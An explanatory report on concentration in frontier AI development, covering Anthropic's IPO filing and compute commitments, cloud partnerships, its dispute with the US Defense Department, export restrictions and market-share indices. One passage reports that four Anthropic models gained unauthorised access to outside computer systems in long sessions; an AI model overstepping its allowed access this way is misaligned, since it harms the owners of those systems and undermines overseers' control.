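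Anthropic's spending commitments could make its financing circular later. They came to $895.4 billion in the November amendment, nearly all for computing, and about half is due before the end of 2030. That total leaves out a further $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements with no fixed amount. It owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. If sales stalled at the third-quarter level, Anthropic would have to pay partly with investors' money.

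The three cloud companies account for about 30 percent of the $895.4 billion, so most of the committed spending does not return directly to the investors that resell Claude. But the risk extends beyond one company. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than investors expect, in which share prices would fall, borrowers would struggle to repay debts, and suppliers would never receive the revenue that customers had promised them.

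Anthropic's net loss greatly overstates what it lost from running its business. The company reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3 billion of it came from convertible notes and similar instruments. Accounting rules treat the notes as a debt that rises and falls with the value of the shares the lender could claim. As Anthropic became more valuable, the recorded debt grew, and the company booked the increase as a loss without spending any cash. Its operating loss over the same period was $1.26 billion.

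### Paying a rival for computers

Anthropic rents access to Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI, a rival developer. Payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The figure was $1.25 billion a month when SpaceX filed for its share sale in May. The new rate comes to about $37 billion a year, more than half of Anthropic's third-quarter sales pace.

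According to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice from 2027 onwards. This protects Anthropic if demand falls, but it also lets a competitor withdraw a large part of Anthropic's computing capacity within three months.

This kind of deal can both increase and reduce concentration at the frontier. A company with spare chips may earn more by renting them to the leader than by training its own model on them, in which case the leader would have one fewer challenger. But the rent also gives the company money to keep competing. These deals also make SpaceX's accounts harder to interpret, since Anthropic's payments for chips aren't evidence that customers want Grok.

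These contracts are more valuable because computing capacity is scarce. Anthropic competes for it with companies that own data centres and design their own chips, and it told investors that the chipmaker TSMC had at times been unable to meet demand. When Anthropic had to buy extra capacity at short notice in the third quarter, it spent $5 billion on contracts that cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. That helped turn a $974 million operating profit into a $567 million loss. A newcomer without long contracts would pay those higher prices for all its computing.

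### Who controls Anthropic after the listing

The November listing raised $81.3 billion, The Paypers reported, and a private placement with chip and cloud companies raised another $26 billion, so suppliers provided about a quarter of the total. Google had an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares in the placement at the public offering price.

These investors got little formal power in return. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while strategic business partners mainly hold Class N shares, which have the same economic rights but almost no votes. Class N shares generally convert to Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer.

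Anthropic's seven co-founders control a single Class F share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters but no claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board (four of seven directors, according to OnlyCFO). Anthropic set up the trust to balance profit against its public mission of developing AI responsibly, and the trustees have no financial interest in the company.

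Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the documents to mean that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees join them, and that the Trust will run the company once enough founders have left. Either way, outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders on general matters. Amazon and Google can waive the caps on their stakes, 12 percent for Amazon and 14.99 percent for Google, but a larger holding of non-voting shares would still not give them control of the board.

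The cloud companies' influence comes from contracts. They decide how hard to sell Claude, run much of the computing that Anthropic needs, and collect payments from its customers. At the end of 2025 they were responsible for collecting 60 percent of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic. Anthropic warned that the cloud companies could favour their own models and that they have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms".

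### OpenAI and the terms of cloud partnerships

OpenAI's figures are harder to check because it has not published audited accounts. In April 2026 it stated that business customers brought in more than 40 percent of its revenue, but it has not disclosed how it separates business from consumer accounts. If the figure is accurate, up to 60 percent came from other customers, presumably mostly chatbot subscribers. Anthropic's 83 percent is not directly comparable because it measures how customers pay, not who they are.

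OpenAI's funding is structured much like Anthropic's. Microsoft and OpenAI jointly announced in October 2025 that Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI's for-profit company and that OpenAI would buy an additional $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The announcement included totals but not the contracts behind them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called going public in 2026 "ill-advised", according to Yeni Şafak.

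The best independent evidence on such contracts comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can order companies to hand over documents. In January 2025 its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies received significant equity and some rights to share in revenue. Some also obtained rights to be consulted, a degree of control, or exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services, so the contracts themselves required circular financing.

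The staff also found that the partners exchanged information unavailable to outsiders, including technical and business details. They warned that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to obtain computing power and skilled workers, and could raise the cost of switching to another cloud company. The report did not accuse any company of breaking the law. It predates Anthropic's largest commitments, so it is good evidence of how these partnerships began but weaker evidence of their present terms.

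The exchange of information matters most for openness. A developer can be closed to the public and academic researchers but fairly open with its cloud partner, even when that partner trains competing models.

### How fixed bills could encourage secrecy

Large commitments to buy computing increase what a developer loses when a rival copies its methods. Suppose a developer has yearly sales of $60 billion and spends $35 billion on computing, and a rival uses one of the developer's published methods to win customers who account for a tenth of those sales. If the developer can cut its computing in line with sales, it loses $6 billion of revenue and saves $3.5 billion, so its profit falls by $2.5 billion. If it must pay for the computing regardless, its profit falls by the full $6 billion, or 2.4 times as much.

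The example assumes that the idle chips have no other use. Anthropic could use some of them for training, and it could end the SpaceXAI deal, so the real effect would be smaller but in the same direction.

The effect of partner fees is less simple. A fee of 16 cents on the dollar reduces the developer's profit on each sale, so it loses less when an imitator takes a customer. But the fee also leaves less money to cover fixed costs, so the developer needs more sales or higher prices to break even. It can charge high prices only while its model does something cheaper ones do not. Moonshot, for example, offers its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

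That advantage lasts only months. Models released in the previous six months supplied more than 80 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, and the research institute Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months. A published method that let rivals catch up two months sooner would shorten the period in which a new Claude model earns most of its money. Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to delay publishing the methods behind its newest models, but a much weaker reason to keep old methods secret permanently.

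None of this proves that Anthropic's managers reason this way. The same figures fit the simpler explanation that developers keep secrets because they are rivals and that business revenue and computing contracts only raise the stakes. The filing's list of risks cannot settle the question, because company lawyers include almost anything that might later hurt investors. Anthropic lists competition from Google and OpenAI, misuse of its models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and copyright disputes over training, without ranking them.

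### What a listing makes public

The SEC listing process made Anthropic more open about its finances. Anthropic left the contract table blank in its first confidential draft, in five confidential amendments and in the public filing of October, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Readers who added up the contracts themselves reached totals from $637 billion to $807 billion. Anthropic filled in the table a week later. It has also published its definition of run rate, which matches the method that Reuters Breakingviews had earlier attributed to an unnamed source.

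SEC rules require a company to tell investors about its finances, ownership and main risks, but not to publish a model's design, training data or training methods. A company can also redact parts of the contracts it files if those parts are not material to investors and it normally treats them as confidential. Anthropic's prospectus runs to 335 pages, 94 of them on risk, but contains far more information about the price of computing than about how to train Claude.

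Safety incidents are a partial exception, because they can affect share value. Anthropic told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems, in sessions involving roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. It had already reported the incidents, but shareholders can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, which gives the company a stronger reason to describe them accurately.

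## Government as customer and regulator

Government agencies supply less than 2 percent of Anthropic's revenue, but US officials have powers that other customers lack. They can classify a developer's work, test its models before public release and bar other companies from using them. Even if agencies spent very little, these powers could concentrate frontier AI development among fewer companies or make it more secretive.

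### What the contracts are worth

By July 2025 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had made agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's agreement was to run for two years, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the company's later dispute with the department.

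The $200 million is a maximum, and actual payments can be far lower. When the department announced OpenAI's agreement in June 2025, it committed $1,999,998, or 1 percent of the maximum, and could add money as it ordered more work. Anthropic is unlikely to reach its maximum, because the department began removing Claude from its systems in March 2026.

The full $200 million ceiling would equal only 4.4 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, or 2.2 percent a year if the department spread it evenly over two years. It equals 0.6 percent of the $33.2 billion that Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026.

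A company of Anthropic's size has little reason to change its research policy for $100 million a year from one agency. A newcomer with annual sales of $400 million might, because the same amount would raise its sales by a quarter. The leading developers could still accept government demands in the hope of winning much larger defence contracts later.

Civilian agencies pay almost nothing for some AI models. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced that OpenAI would offer ChatGPT to each agency for $1 for a year. Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1, and Google charged each agency 47 cents. In September xAI followed with 42 cents. The developers must have expected some other return, such as larger orders once staff got used to the product. Newcomers without rich investors would struggle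 to match these prices. An agency that builds software around a nearly free model may also find it expensive to switch to another when the price rises.

US intelligence and defence agencies gained access to Claude in November 2024 through the data-analysis company Palantir, according to the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. From March 2025 the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

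### The dispute over weapons and surveillance

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for military staff. It told Anthropic to remove every restriction on use and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its terms for the department already permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

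Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contracts from December 2025 to March 2026. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. Anthropic also believed that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help Michael's department move to another supplier.

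On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" provision in all its contracts for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because the law would treat Anthropic as essential to national security and the designation would treat it as a danger.

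Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for agencies such as the Defense Department. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and prohibited military contractors from doing business with Anthropic, even outside defence. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

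### The department's reasons

Michael set out the department's case in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might deteriorate as Anthropic added new data. He also objected that Anthropic had sought a role in approving operations, questioned the use of its technology in one operation and taken the dispute to the press.

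The objection to restrictions applies even without a technical fault. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael argued that the department's suppliers include weapons developers, which cannot use software whose terms forbid weapons development. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, similarly wrote in April that the military needs full access to any model in its sensitive systems, as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied in February that the department wanted mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD.

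Thayer (2026) made the most general form of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He wrote that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses of an important system creates uncertainty for commanders. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, and neither Anthropic nor Lin disputed the department's right to do so. The legal fight was over whether the department could also stop its contractors from using Claude.

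The evidence in the California case weakened the department's technical claims. Anthropic submitted evidence that a deployed Claude model cannot change by itself and that Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see the department's prompts. The department did not rebut this evidence, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

The claim about an approval role came from a meeting on 4 December. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders offered the department exceptions to the two restrictions if officials called the company in real time for permission. Michael took this as a demand for a veto, though Anthropic could present it as a concession.

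### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. Section 3252 of the defence procurement code dates from 2010, when Congress was worried about attacks on military computer systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines risk more broadly.

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
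| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Court | Federal district court, Northern California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, against the government | 25 September 2026, for the government, 2–1 |
| Late November 2026 | Designation void | Designation in force, rehearing request pending |

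Lin had suspended the Section 3252 designation and both February orders on 26 March. In August she ruled that an honest disagreement over contract terms did not make Anthropic an adversary. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to impose the wider ban on contractors, and that the government had denied Anthropic a hearing and punished it for its speech.

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation during the case, partly because the country was at war. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law does not require bad motives. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority counted that training as manipulation of the product. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and warning that officials could now designate any contractor whose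 lawful restrictions they disliked.

The majority's reading could extend well beyond AI. According to National Law Review, a software company that can cut off a nonpaying customer or send out updates might also meet the definition.

The rulings also conflict on why the government acted. Lin found that nobody in the department had raised a supply-chain risk before the dispute became public, and that the punishment came a day after Amodei's statement. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the department acted because Anthropic rejected the contract clause. It noted that the department had done business with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy on AI safety. Lin took the continued negotiations as evidence that officials did not really fear Anthropic, while the majority took them as evidence that officials were not punishing its opinions.

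If Lin is right, a developer that argues with officials in public risks losing government business and perhaps other customers, so other developers have a reason to keep such arguments private. On the majority's account, developers are under pressure to accept the government's terms, which would change what customers may do with models but would not by itself make developers publish less.

There is little evidence that the dispute has silenced anyone. In a public court filing supporting Anthropic in the California case, 38 employees of AI companies predicted that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about AI risks. The government argued that Anthropic itself continued to speak freely. Lin replied that her injunction had protected the company in the meantime.

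On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

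### What exclusion costs and who gains

Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the ceiling of its defence agreement. Most of the government's financial leverage over Anthropic therefore comes from companies that sell to the government and also use Claude.

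Anthropic made the estimate itself to support its lawsuit. By the time of the first injunction, more than 100 business customers had already contacted the company with concerns about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the US Food and Drug Administration.

Anthropic's total revenue nevertheless grew by 145 percent in the second quarter, which suggests that the remaining designation did limited damage to its overall sales. The growth is not evidence that the full restrictions would have been harmless, because Lin's injunction blocked the broadest ones from late March.

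Under that designation, contractors may not use Claude "as part of the performance" of contracts that include the ban. It is unclear whether this allows a contractor to use an accounting program that runs on Claude. National Law Review expects some contractors to remove Anthropic's products altogether to avoid the question. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to create this risk.

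Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the agreement's safeguards as "safety theater". Google was already a supplier, as the department had launched GenAI.mil with Gemini in December 2025.

Excluding a developer raises concentration among defence suppliers. If four developers each had a quarter of the department's AI spending, and it dropped one and split the spending equally among the other three, the HHI would rise from 2,500 to 3,333. Excluding Anthropic could lower concentration in the commercial market, where it is one of the largest sellers, because contractors that leave it may help smaller rivals grow.

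The department could exclude Anthropic because it had alternatives. Hegseth told Amodei that he had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns. Competition among suppliers thus reduced Anthropic's power to set limits. A single dominant developer would have been harder to replace and could have insisted on more.

### Export restrictions on Claude

In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which administers most US controls on commercial exports, restricted exports of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Access to the models stopped for all users until the department lifted the restrictions.

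Export law probably explains why access stopped even for Americans. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. A developer usually knows which company pays for an account but not the nationality of every employee who uses it, so it may be unable to block only foreign users at short notice. In that case, the safe course is to close the service to everyone.

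A halt like this puts far more revenue at risk than a lost defence contract does. At Anthropic's third-quarter sales rate, models less than six months old earned about $147 million a day. Two days without those sales would cost more than the contract's $200 million ceiling. The actual loss in June would have been smaller, since sales were lower then and customers could switch to older Claude models.

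Export restrictions also reduce outsiders' access for reasons unrelated to what business customers want. The fall in access to Claude in June is therefore poor evidence that business revenue makes a developer less open. Such restrictions may still favour large companies in the long run. A developer that can verify each user's nationality and employer could keep serving approved customers during a restriction, and a small company would find a verification system harder to pay for.

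### How government work creates secrecy

Classified work limits what the developer can learn about how its model is used. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts, and it cannot enforce its usage policy by technical means. If the department broke the policy, Anthropic might never find out, and outside researchers would be even less likely to.

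The public learned much of what it knows about this arrangement from the lawsuits. To defend its decision, the department had to give the court an administrative record, which included the memo justifying the designation and emails between Amodei and Michael. Without the dispute, outsiders might not have learned that Anthropic allowed the department uses that its commercial policy forbids. The record contains much less about how Anthropic trains Claude, and rival developers could learn little from it about building a better model.

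Information from government testing can also stay among officials. Before the department deploys a new Claude model, its own staff and outside cloud companies test the model's security and performance, comparing its answers with those of earlier models and people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

Government officials can get information about a model, and access to it, before the public does. In April 2026 Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, before making it available outside the company. It later gave government partners access. At the time, the Defense Department still called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but other agencies wanted the model.

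Governments can publish the results of their pre-release tests of AI models. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to new models before and after release. That November the institute and its British counterpart published a report on their tests of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had tested the model's abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development, and whether users could get round its safeguards. The report gave outside researchers more credible evidence than Anthropic's own tests could have.

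### Clearances and advisers

Security accreditation takes time as well as money. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it received a Top Secret clearance for its facilities. In June 2025 it also received federal authorisation to handle the most sensitive unclassified work on cloud systems. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, so a newcomer that waited 18 months for clearance would probably have to replace its model several times before its first classified sale.

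Developers can reach government customers sooner by selling through an established partner. Agencies began using Claude through Palantir seven months before the June 2025 authorisation. However, the partner may drop a developer that falls out of favour with officials in order to protect its own contracts.

Some developers may also have more influence over future purchases than others. In September 2026 Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a panel that will recommend how the military should use new technologies. Its leaders include Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI, then called xAI, received one of the 2025 agreements. Three watchdog groups sued over the panel's lack of public access, and Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records. She called the panel's activities "entirely opaque and closed to the public", according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and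 Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The case is unresolved. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the project, says that taking part brings no advantage in government purchasing.

### Public money for open research

Governments can also pay for the computing that researchers outside the leading companies lack. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation and other agencies began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academic researchers computing time, data and models. Nvidia and Microsoft together contributed tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing and support, and OpenAI and Anthropic also took part. The programme widens access to computing, but its partial reliance on these companies may limit how much it reduces their dominance.

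Switzerland has gone further by funding the training of a public model. In September 2025 two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model they trained on the centre's Alps computer. They published the weights of its 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions, the training code and methods, and documentation of the data. Anyone can download the weights, including companies that want to sell products based on them.

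The universities had no chatbot business to protect, so they lost no gross profit by publishing. Apertus was not a frontier model, though, and the Alps supercomputer has about 10,000 of the Nvidia chips best suited to training AI models, far fewer than the leading developers use. Public funding on the Swiss scale can keep methods and trained models available to researchers, but it would have to grow many times over to add another competitor at the frontier.

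## Market and capability measures of concentration

Frontier AI development looks more concentrated by revenue than by computing power or capability. Anthropic and OpenAI receive most of what customers spend on AI models, but they use well under half of the world's AI computing power, and no developer keeps the technical lead for long.

### Revenue

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Anthropic accounted for about $65 billion of the August figure and OpenAI for a little over $40 billion. Anthropic's figure is higher because it reports cloud sales before subtracting cloud providers' fees. Without those fees, it would be nearer $54 billion, if they still take about a sixth of the total.

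The other companies devoted to building models are far behind. Each of them, including the Chinese labs and France's Mistral, had annual revenue below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026, according to You and Bye.

The technology publication The Information tracks 34 leading AI start-ups. Its May 2026 report, *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*, became the most widely quoted measure of concentration in the industry. According to MT Newswires' *Market Chatter* (2026), the 34 companies had a combined run rate of about $80 billion, up 112 percent in six months, and Anthropic and OpenAI's share had risen by 4.5 percentage points. The combined run rate of the other 32 companies rose by half, from about $5.9 billion to $8.8 billion, while that of the two leaders more than doubled.

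The 89 percent figure depends heavily on which companies count as start-ups. Hwang, of the Korean news site DigitalToday, notes that it leaves out publicly traded companies such as Google and Microsoft, as well as start-ups that rent out Nvidia chips. Anthropic, the largest seller in the count, has been publicly traded since November, so a strict definition of "start-up" would now exclude it.

The count also includes companies that build applications on other developers' models, such as the coding tool Cursor. When a programmer pays Cursor and Cursor pays Anthropic for Claude, the same dollar appears in both companies' revenue. The leaders also don't keep all the revenue they book. OpenAI must pay Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue through 2030, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*.

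### What businesses report and what they pay

Three organisations regularly publish figures on which models businesses use, and each has a financial interest in the answer.

Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, put companies' annual spending on deploying AI at $177 billion in its yearly report on business AI, *2026* (2026). According to 岳's *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026), the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 US decision-makers for the report between 8 and 26 September. Menlo estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 69 percent of this spending, up from 50 percent a year earlier. Of spending on model APIs alone, Anthropic's share rose from 40 to 55 percent and OpenAI's from 27 to 31, while Google's fell from 21 to 9.

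Menlo also used public accounts and third-party data, according to *Компании увеличили расходы на внедрение ИИ в 5,4 раза* (2026). Its estimates are therefore not an independent check on the revenue figures, because both may use some of the same numbers.

Andreessen Horowitz, another venture-capital firm and an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 senior executives at large companies for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026). OpenAI received about 56 percent of these companies' spending on models. About 78 percent of the companies used OpenAI's models in live products or operations, and 44 percent used Anthropic's. The firm did not choose the executives at random and warned that their companies may be unusually advanced in AI.

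Timing and sampling, rather than the investors' interests, could explain most of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues published in January, before Anthropic's sales multiplied, and expected its share to keep rising. They also excluded AI coding start-ups, which were among Anthropic's heaviest users.

Ramp, which issues company payment cards, bases its index on actual payments. The index covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts a business as a developer's customer in any month when it pays that developer, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). Ramp's economist Kharazian reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) that 44.8 percent of these businesses paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI and 6.3 percent paid SpaceXAI. Anthropic had passed OpenAI on this measure in April. Several of Ramp's investors also back Anthropic (Freedom Bunker, *1%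 Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending*, 2026), but Kharazian's recent posts have argued that AI spending is stalling, which is probably not what those investors want to hear.

A company that spends $20 a month counts as much as one that spends $2 million, and a company that pays two developers counts for both, so these percentages are not market shares. They do show how common it is to use more than one supplier. Only 56.8 percent of Ramp's businesses paid for any AI in October, so at least 28.6 percent (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8), or half of the paying businesses, must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. Kharazian reports in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16 percent of all businesses paid both early in 2026, up from 8 percent a year before.

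Academic studies of usage mostly rely on data from intermediaries that offer many developers' models through one account. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) examined requests to hosted open-weight models and found that the two most popular model families, both from DeepSeek, received 57 percent of the requests in its published sample. Demand can therefore be concentrated on one developer even when anyone can run its models.

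### One index, four markets

The API shares in Menlo's report are complete enough to calculate an HHI. The squares of 55, 31 and 9 are 3,025, 961 and 81, which sum to 4,067.

The Chinese developers fall within the remaining 5 percent. Open-weight models received 4 percent of business spending on models, and 61 percent of that went to Moonshot's Kimi models. Kimi's share of total spending was therefore about 2.4 percent, which adds 6 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. DeepSeek's 0.6 percent share adds less than one point. The index comes to roughly 4,070, more than twice the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. Kimi's share overstates Moonshot's income, since other companies can host the model and keep the fee.

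The table repeats the calculation for a narrower market, for The Information's start-ups and for a much wider market.

| Market | Anthropic | OpenAI | All others | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two leaders' recognised revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 63% | 37% | none | about 5,330 | 1.9 |
| 34 AI start-ups, run rate, May 2026 | 50% | 39% | 11% | about 4,020 | 2.5 |
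| Business spending on model APIs, with Google and Chinese developers, September 2026 | 55% | 31% | 14% | about 4,070 | 2.5 |
| All generative AI, with Microsoft as well, mid-2026 | 32.5% | 20% | 47.5% | 1,460 to 2,310 | 4.3 to 6.9 |

The top row uses $16.96 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI, the latter from Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue* puts Anthropic at about half of the start-ups' total, which leaves OpenAI with 39 percent.

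The bottom row requires an assumption about how revenue is divided among the remaining companies. Exponential View, a technology newsletter that You and Bye cite, estimated that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year, but the split of the other $95 billion is not clear from that total. The index is about 1,460 if many small firms share that revenue, and at most about 2,310 if no other company sells more than OpenAI, so it could fall above or below the 1,800 line.

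Adding Google and the Chinese developers therefore hardly changes the result, because their share of business spending on APIs is small, but adding Microsoft and all other sellers of AI products changes it substantially. Wang and colleagues found that Microsoft led in office assistants and coding tools at large companies, and that 65 percent of the executives preferred established suppliers when they had the choice.

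The right market for measuring concentration depends on the question. Office workers can choose between Microsoft's assistant and ChatGPT, so both belong in a market for finished products. But selling an assistant does not make a company a competitor in training frontier models, since it may use another developer's models. Microsoft's coding tool, GitHub Copilot, was one of Anthropic's largest customers in 2025. The API market better measures concentration among developers, though it leaves out consumer subscriptions.

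The index is almost meaningless under the widest market definitions. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* reports that estimates of "the AI market" in 2025 ranged from Menlo's $37 billion to the $1.478 trillion that the research firm Gartner forecast for all AI spending. Anthropic's 2025 revenue would be 12 percent of the lower figure and 0.3 percent of the higher one. Menlo now gives $33 billion for that year.

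### Has concentration risen or fallen?

Based on Menlo's market share figures, the HHI for API spending rose by at least 1,150 points between 2025 and 2026. The 2025 shares of 40, 27 and 21 percent give an HHI between 2,770 and 2,914, depending on how the other sellers split the remaining 12 percent.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reported the opposite trend. Its HHI for the sale of model output fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 percent and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13 percent. Du called the 2026 figure "moderately concentrated" based on the old threshold of 2,500 for high concentration, but it is still highly concentrated under the current threshold.

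Two differences probably account for the conflict. Du's series stops before most of Anthropic's growth in 2026, and his shares cannot describe what US businesses spend, because DeepSeek has well under 1 percent of that spending. An earlier Menlo Ventures (2025) report gives some support for a fall in concentration followed by a rise. It put OpenAI's share of the business market at half at the end of 2023, which alone contributes 2,500 points to the index. For mid-2025, it put Anthropic at 32 percent, OpenAI at 25, Google at 20 and Meta at 9, for an index of about 2,130 plus a little for the rest. Those shares measured use rather than spending, so part of the later jump comes from the change of measure.

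### Computing power

Computing power is less concentrated among the developers than revenue. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much computing five frontier developers used for research, training and serving customers in December 2025. It measured computing in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Developer | Median estimate, H100 equivalents | 90 percent range | Share of the five |
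|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | 10% |

The HHI for these five is about 2,220, close to the 2,000 that five equal users would produce. Google had more computing power than Anthropic, but nine months later Menlo estimated that Google's share of API spending was a sixth of Anthropic's. Google's and Meta's ranges are wide because outsiders cannot tell how much of each company's computing goes to its AI lab.

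Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five developers together probably used less than half. It expected the leaders' share to grow.

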